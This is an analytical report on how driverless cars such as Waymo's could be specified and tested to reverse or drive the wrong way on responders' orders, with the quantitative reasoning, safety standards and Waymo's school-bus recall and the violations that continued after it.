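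The researchers built and tested nothing, so the paper has no results of its own. It cites other researchers' gesture recogniser, which under controlled conditions was right almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that their sample of incidents is small and that companies and public bodies report such events inconsistently.

They also give no threshold for acting on the two estimates, but a simple one follows from the costs. Let H be the harm of acting on a false order and B the harm of ignoring a real one. Acting is better on average when the probability that the order is real exceeds:

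H ÷ (H + B)

A single confidence threshold can't work for both a short reverse and driving against traffic, because a mistake could do much more harm in the second case. The ratios in this example are invented. If wrongly backing up five metres is nine times as bad as wrongly staying put, the car needs to be 90 per cent sure before it reverses. If wrongly driving against traffic is 999 times as bad as wrongly staying put, it needs to be 99.9 per cent sure. Software that is 97 per cent sure of a gesture and 95 per cent sure of the person's authority is about 92 per cent sure of both, if its errors are unrelated, which is enough for the short reverse but far too little for the highway.

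### Two specifications side by side

The following specifications are illustrative, and no company or regulator has adopted them. They use the stopping distances and proofs of authority from earlier sections.

| | Backing up 5 metres | Driving the wrong way to the last exit |
|---|---|---|
| Who may authorise it | A uniformed officer or firefighter beside an emergency vehicle, or a remote employee who is talking to one | Whoever controls the closure, by a signed message or a call that the company checks with the police dispatcher |
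| What to verify first | 7 metres behind the car are free of vehicles and hoses, and nobody is within 2 metres of its path | Police have blocked the road and every ramp, the last vehicle has cleared the stretch, fire engines are waiting or have their own lane, and a patrol car will lead |
| Speed limit | 1 metre per second | 10 metres per second |
| Distance limit | 5 metres for each order | To the named exit, and never more than 3 kilometres |
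| Time limit | Start within 30 seconds or ask again | The expiry time in the order, with a fresh confirmation every 10 seconds |
| When to abort | Someone comes within 2 metres, a sensor fails or anyone signals it to stop | An oncoming vehicle appears, a confirmation fails to arrive or the patrol car is lost from view |
| What aborting means | Stop at once | Pull onto the shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call the company |
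| When normal rules return | A responder or remote employee releases the car | The car has left the highway and is facing the right way on an open road |

The 7 metres are the 5-metre manoeuvre plus a 2-metre margin, which is slightly more than the car needs to stop for a firefighter walking towards it. If only 3 metres are clear, the car could back up 1 metre and tell the responder why it stopped. A firefighter who needs more than 5 metres can give the order again, which makes the car repeat its checks.

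The two manoeuvres differ most in what happens when they go wrong. A reversing car can stop anywhere along its 5 metres and be little worse off than before. A car halfway down a closed highway has nowhere safe to stop, and the shoulder is only the least bad option, because a driver who has got past the block can hit even a parked car on a bend. Aborting is therefore an adequate safeguard for the reversing car, but nearly all of the safety of the wrong-way trip must come from checks made before it starts.

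### What the car can check for itself

| Condition | Can the car check it? | Whose word it needs otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, distance and time limits | Yes | |
| People, hoses and vehicles just behind | Yes, if its low sensors work | |
| The person giving the order has authority | Partly, from uniform and vehicles | The dispatcher |
| The fire engine needs this space | Partly | The crew |
| No oncoming vehicle within view | Yes, for perhaps 300 metres | |
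| The road is blocked upstream | No | The officer at the block |
| Every ramp is closed | No | The officers at the ramps |
| The last vehicle has cleared the stretch | No | The patrol car that followed it |
| Fire engines are waiting or keeping to their own lane | No | The commander at the scene |

When the car reverses a short distance, it depends on other people mainly for the order itself. If the order is wrong, the car has usually just moved 5 metres unnecessarily. The wrong-way trip depends on four reports that the car can't check. If each is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are unrelated, all four are right about 96 per cent of the time, so about one trip in 25 would start with at least one false report. Signing the message doesn't make the reports more accurate.

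Repeated confirmations help with a different problem, a closure that ends too early. Suppose officers are blocking traffic one kilometre beyond the exit, and they leave while the robotaxi is still driving toward it. A car entering at 30 metres per second reaches the exit 33 seconds later. If the robotaxi was less than 33 seconds from the exit when the officers left, it will already be off the highway. Otherwise, it has at least 33 seconds before it meets the car. If confirmations arrive every 10 seconds and stop when the officers leave, the robotaxi can detect the change with at least 23 seconds left to reach the shoulder. If they arrive every 30 seconds, it may have only 3 seconds. Confirmations don't protect against a driver whom the officers fail to notice.

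### Does the manoeuvre enlarge the operational design domain?

McLachlan and colleagues, following the engineering body SAE, list geography, road type, environment, traffic and speed among the limits of an operational design domain. Backing up 5 metres on a street where the car already drives changes none of these, so one could call it a new skill within the existing domain.

That works only if the domain already includes emergency scenes. If a company excludes them, its software should treat a fire as a reason to stop, so a firefighter may order the car to reverse just after the software has ruled out driving at all. The company would have to add a narrow exception, such as "at an emergency scene, the car may make short movements at walking pace to clear a path". This enlarges the domain slightly, and the company must then test the car among hoses and crouching firefighters.

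Driving the wrong way along a highway would reasonably count as enlarging the domain. The road may be on the company's map, but the direction, the signs and the oncoming hazards are new. The car would be driving itself for several minutes in conditions that its designers have to plan for, even though the company could argue that it was only leaving the domain after a fire had made the road unsuitable.

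The label matters in practice in California because of what companies certify to the DMV about their domains. If the domain leaves out wrong-way travel, the car has to refuse the highway patrol's order, however well the manoeuvre is specified. To include wrong-way travel, a company needs the DMV's approval, and Waymo would first have to get its driverless cars back onto the state's freeways.

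## How could such a manoeuvre be shown to be safe?

A company that wants its cars to reverse for firefighters has to show that they do so when told to and at no other time. It could collect much of that evidence for a short reverse within months. Driving the wrong way off a closed highway is harder to test, because each trial takes longer and much of the danger comes from ramps left open and vehicles missed when the highway was closed, which tests of the car don't measure.

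### Two errors that work against each other

A car can err by staying put after a proper order or by starting a manoeuvre when it shouldn't (a false activation). Engineers can easily reduce either error by accepting more of the other.

The December 2025 school bus recall, which covered Waymos that set off too early, involved something very like a false activation. According to the recall filing published by NHTSA, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A feature meant to keep cars from blocking others had made them move when they should have waited.

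The same trade-off applies to an order to back up. Suppose the software scores how closely each scene resembles such an order, and the car reverses if the score passes a threshold. Suppose also that each of Waymo's 4,488 cars meets one ambiguous scene a week, in which people gesture near an emergency vehicle but nobody orders the car to move. That makes about 233,000 ambiguous scenes a year. Suppose there are only 2,000 real orders a year.

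The table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the average for real orders four standard deviations above the average for ambiguous scenes. The threshold is also measured in standard deviations above the average for ambiguous scenes.

| Threshold | False activations a year | Real orders missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5,300 (1 in 44) | 46 (2%) |
| 3.0 | 315 (1 in 740) | 320 (16%) |
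| 3.7 | 23 (1 in 10,000) | 780 (39%) |
| 4.3 | 2 (1 in 100,000) | 1,200 (60%) |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If wrongly backing up is nine times as bad as wrongly staying put, as in the earlier example, a threshold of 3.7 does the least total harm of the four. If wrongly driving against traffic is 999 times as bad, 4.3 does the least, but the car then fails to follow 60 per cent of genuine orders, so a highway patrol officer couldn't rely on it.

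Improving the evidence helps more than changing the threshold. If calling the company separated the two averages by six standard deviations, a car with a false activation rate of one in 10,000 would miss only about 1 per cent of real orders.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate p and the company runs n independent trials. The chance that all of them go well is:

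(1 − p)ⁿ

For small p, this chance falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The hours in this table are based on assumed times of five minutes for each trial of a short reverse, including setting up the scene, and half an hour for each wrong-way trip.

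| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials | Hours for the short reverse | Hours for the wrong-way trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | 150 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

Ten cars running eight hours a day would complete 30,000 short reverses in about a month. The same number of wrong-way trips on a single test track would take more than five years.

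One failure raises the number of trials required from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to 63,000. If engineers then change the software to prevent another failure, the earlier trials apply only to the old version, so a strict tester would start the count again.

The trials must also be independent. If the same firefighter in the same jacket makes the same gesture 30,000 times on a dry afternoon, the company learns very little about any other scene. It would need to vary the clothing, the light, the weather, the street and the behaviour of people behind the car, in roughly the proportions its cars will encounter.

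At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a large fleet would have 23 false activations a year, or one about every 16 days, as the first table shows. This might be tolerable for a short reverse, because the car still checks behind itself. If one in 100 of these reverses hit somebody, there would be about one collision every four years. On an open highway, 23 wrong-way trips a year would be intolerable, because each car would meet oncoming traffic within seconds.

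The company would need about 700,000 trials without a false activation to show that the fleet would have no more than one a year. If each car encountered one ambiguous scene a week, the whole fleet would take three years to encounter that many.

### What each kind of test can establish

Simulation is the cheapest way to run many trials. Engineers can take a recording of one fire scene and vary it thousands of times, with a hose two metres further back or a firefighter stepping out half a second later. They can also simulate head-on encounters that would be too dangerous to stage with real cars. These runs can show whether the planning software stays within its speed and distance limits, and which combinations of events make it fail. But simulated firefighters do only what they are programmed to do, and simulated smoke may not affect a camera as real smoke does. Even a million runs without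 a failure are therefore evidence only about the simulation, and the company still has to show how closely it matches real roads.

On a closed course, testers can use real sensors, brakes, hoses and people, with dummies where a person would be in danger. They can measure a reversing car's stopping distance, check whether it detects someone crouching, and ask firefighters from several departments to signal in their own way. But a closed course leaves out the main hazard of driving the wrong way on a highway, which is that a police officer might wrongly report that a ramp is shut. Because the track is always closed, tests there can't measure how often this happens. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 such reports is wrong would require checking about 3,000 real closures and finding no errors.

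Waymo's problems with school buses show that a short session may settle little. In early December 2025, the Austin school district lent the company a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo worked there with two cars for four hours. Afterwards "they had another two or three violations", said Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said its work with the district was to collect data on light patterns, so it may not have meant the session to prove a fix. But even if each car had met a bus every two minutes for four hours without a mistake, the 240 trials would have ruled out only a failure rate above about 1 in 80.

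Before letting its cars reverse on an officer's order, a company could run the new software silently across the fleet, recording when it would have reversed while the car drove normally. If each car met one ambiguous scene a week, Waymo's fleet would collect 30,000 in less than seven weeks. Reviewers could measure false activations by checking only the times when the software would have moved the car. Missed orders would be harder to find, because reviewers would have to search the recordings for officers the software had missed. Reviewers also couldn't learn from this test how a crew reacts once the car starts to move.

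Supervised road tests, with a trained driver behind the wheel, include those reactions. They are better for finding unexpected problems than for measuring rare failures, partly because collecting enough real orders could take years. If a car received one order to reverse every 100,000 miles, 300 orders would take 30 million miles, or more than eight years for a hundred test cars each driving 100 miles a day. Even 300 clean responses would rule out only a failure rate above 1 in 100. The driver will also take over whenever the car seems about to make a mistake, and engineers can then only estimate what the car would have done.

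Incident review finds failures that designers did not think to test. After a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, investigators found that the car had first stopped, then continued because a remote employee gave it a wrong answer, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A simulation of the software alone would have missed this. But investigators can review only the incidents that somebody notices, and they rarely know how many similar encounters went well.

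### What TÜV SÜD examined in 2024

In 2024 the testing company TÜV SÜD assessed Waymo's programme for working with responders against AVSC-I-01-2024, a set of best-practice guidelines from SAE. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD found the programme consistent with industry standards. The programme included a guide for responders, and its training had by then reached more than 15,000 people at over 75 agencies.

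TÜV SÜD also took part in closed-course tests. Waymo said these confirmed that its cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes. Its announcement does not mention reversing or driving the wrong way, and gives no number of trials, list of gestures or failure rate.

The review is reasonable evidence that Waymo had a serious training programme and that its cars could follow some instructions under test conditions. It is weak evidence about Waymo's 2026 cars, which run later software. In May 2026 a Waymo recognised an officer's signal to stop, then moved off after losing sight of the officer. A car with that fault could still pass any test in which the officer stays in view.

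### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 ask for

Older vehicle safety standards concentrate on parts and software that malfunction. ISO 21448 instead covers functional insufficiencies, the design shortcomings that NHTSA complained of in its July 2026 letter. Koopman and Widen explain that the shortcoming can lie in the specification or in the technology. For example, the specification is insufficient if it omits what the car should do when a firefighter pushes both palms towards it, and the technology is insufficient if the cameras can't distinguish a crouching firefighter through smoke.

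Under ISO 21448, a company should find the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and keep reducing the number of unknown hazardous situations until no unreasonable risk remains. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a company can write a sufficiently complete specification before it puts the cars on the road. They add that the standard generally assumes harm will come from crashes. An engineer could therefore apply it carefully to a car that reverses but give little thought to one that stays in front of a fire engine.

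UL 4600 applies to the whole driverless system. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It covers damage to property and the environment as well as injuries, and strongly recommends adding up the risks instead of judging each one separately.

In a safety case for backing up five metres, the company might claim that the car moves only on a genuine order, stops before touching anyone, and stays back until someone releases it. Silent running across the fleet could support the claim about genuine orders, and closed-course measurements could support the one about stopping. The company would also have to explain what happens when its evidence is wrong, for instance if mud covers a rear sensor. For the wrong-way trip, the safety case would have to cover the police procedures for closing the road,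 because the car's safety depends on them.

Neither standard's definition of safety includes a failure rate. ISO 21448 relies on what risk society considers unreasonable, and UL 4600 lets the author of the safety case define what counts as safe. So a company could write a coherent safety case around a target that firefighters would reject. A regulator or city that wanted a particular rate would have to set it.

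### Do low crash rates settle the question?

Waymo's crash record is good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. There were 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The comparison counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

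The company analyses its own data, but a difference of this size is unlikely to come only from its choice of method. It also matters for reversing, because a car that is good at detecting people and braking in traffic has some of the abilities it needs behind a fire engine. When a child ran out from behind a double-parked car in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The child had minor injuries.

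But a rare manoeuvre can be dangerous without much affecting the average crash rate. The fleet's total mileage grew by about 50 million miles in the three months to June, or about 200 million miles a year, according to Waymo's figures (Waymo, 2026). At the recorded crash rate, the fleet would be in about 137 injury crashes a year. If false activations on highways caused five more, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82 per cent to about 81. That change would be hard to notice in the annual figures, even if all five crashes were head-on. The human benchmarks on Waymo's safety site are for surface streets, so they can't be compared directly with freeway driving.

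In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that a good average safety record doesn't excuse a known failure in one situation. He wants a robotaxi to be no more dangerous in any given situation than a "careful and competent human driver". Someone who repeatedly passed school buses illegally could not avoid a ticket by pointing to a good record elsewhere. According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA similarly looks for a pattern of incidents tied to one behaviour and has not historically weighed that pattern against a vehicle's overall record.

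Koopman concentrates on clear-cut situations that a reasonable human driver would have well under control. In those, a company should either fix the car's behaviour or keep its cars away from the situation. This restriction is his answer to the objection that anyone can make a driver look bad by dividing driving into enough small situations. A robotaxi that prevents hundreds of injuries will still be worse than a careful human in some situations, and keeping it off the road until it has no such weakness could lead to more deaths.

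Backing up for a fire engine falls within that standard, since most drivers can do it. Fire scenes are harder to avoid than stopped school buses. Koopman suggests that Waymo could avoid the buses by using the timetables that school districts publish, but a company can't know in advance where fires will be. If its cars can't reverse reliably for firefighters, it would have to leave the city or have another quick way to move the cars. The wrong-way trip is much easier to avoid, because the company can keep its cars off highways.

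Koopman's comparison with human drivers is less convincing, because robotaxis are on the road for much more of the day than private cars. He divides Austin's 24 recorded school bus violations by about 200 Waymos to get 12 per cent, and estimates that about 1 per cent of human drivers were caught. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it estimated that 2,000 Waymos were driving about two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each. A typical American car covers perhaps 230. Adjusting for distance reduces the gap from about twelvefold to about threefold, which is still poor for a company that promised to do better than people around school buses.

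His argument about old mileage is stronger. Waymo drove most of its miles with earlier software, so those miles may not predict how the current version behaves. The school bus filing supports his argument. According to Waymo, the fault appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, so the millions of miles driven before that release could not have revealed it.

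### The school bus update, before and after

Waymo first detected the fault through field monitoring on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past the bus's extended stop arm. Its engineers identified the cause in October. After what the recall filing calls successful validation, Waymo sent the update to its cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December, after every car had received the update. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

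The violations continued. The districts' counts come from several news reports and an NHTSA email, and the last row comes from the recall query NHTSA opened in November 2026.

| Who counted | Before the update was complete | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | 19 | 5 more by mid-January 2026 |
| Atlanta public schools | 6 since May 2025 | 3 more by late January 2026 |
| NHTSA | A minority, number confidential | "A majority", number confidential |

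In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA email of 24 November, Topka (2025) cited the 19 Austin incidents and asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo declined. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports a twentieth citation after the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the next four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Blad gives a total of 23 for Austin instead of 24.

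Five of the first 19 violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that the update was in place. The company was still sending it out until 17 November, so some of those cars may have been running the old software, but the slow rollout can't explain the violations in December and January.

The district's counts are too small to show whether the update helped. Austin's first 19 violations fell within about 13 school weeks, and the next five within five or six. At the old rate, there would have been seven or eight in that time. But even if the update had changed nothing, there would be about a one-in-five chance of seeing five or fewer. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement", which could well be true.

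The update may have fixed one of several causes. Atlanta's violations began in May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), months before the August release that Waymo blamed. Hafezizadeh said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some didn't stop at all. Koopman notes that many cars in the videos never visibly slowed, which doesn't fit the filing's explanation that cars moved off to get out of someone's way. A remote employee's mistake partly caused the 12 January incident. A company can fix the fault it has found, test the fix properly and still have cars that drive past school buses for other reasons.

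NHTSA opened its query on 6 November 2026, and it covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is also hard to interpret without the totals. The period after the fix was much longer than the few months in which Waymo says the fault was active, and the fleet grew, so most incidents could have come afterwards even if each car was making fewer mistakes. To tell whether the cars had improved, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses they met in each period.

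Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In January it said its cars met thousands of school buses a week. If they met 3,000 stopped buses a week over 20 school weeks and made no mistakes, the 3/n rule would put the failure rate below 1 in 20,000. But a lack of citations doesn't show that there were no mistakes. A district usually needs a camera on the bus to issue a citation, and the first event in Waymo's own filing didn't lead to one.

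Later quick fixes have had similar trouble. In June 2026, Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* listed school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones as problems that recurred after Waymo said it was handling them. That November, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, but three more cars entered such lanes three days later, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

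Austin could challenge Waymo's account because it had put cameras on all 519 of its school buses before the robotaxis began passing them. Fire departments have no comparable record of the times a driverless car fails to back up. If a company released an update to help its cars follow responders' orders and then heard no complaints, crews might just have stopped filing reports. To find out whether the update worked, a city would have to log every order its crews give to a driverless car, including the ones the car follows.
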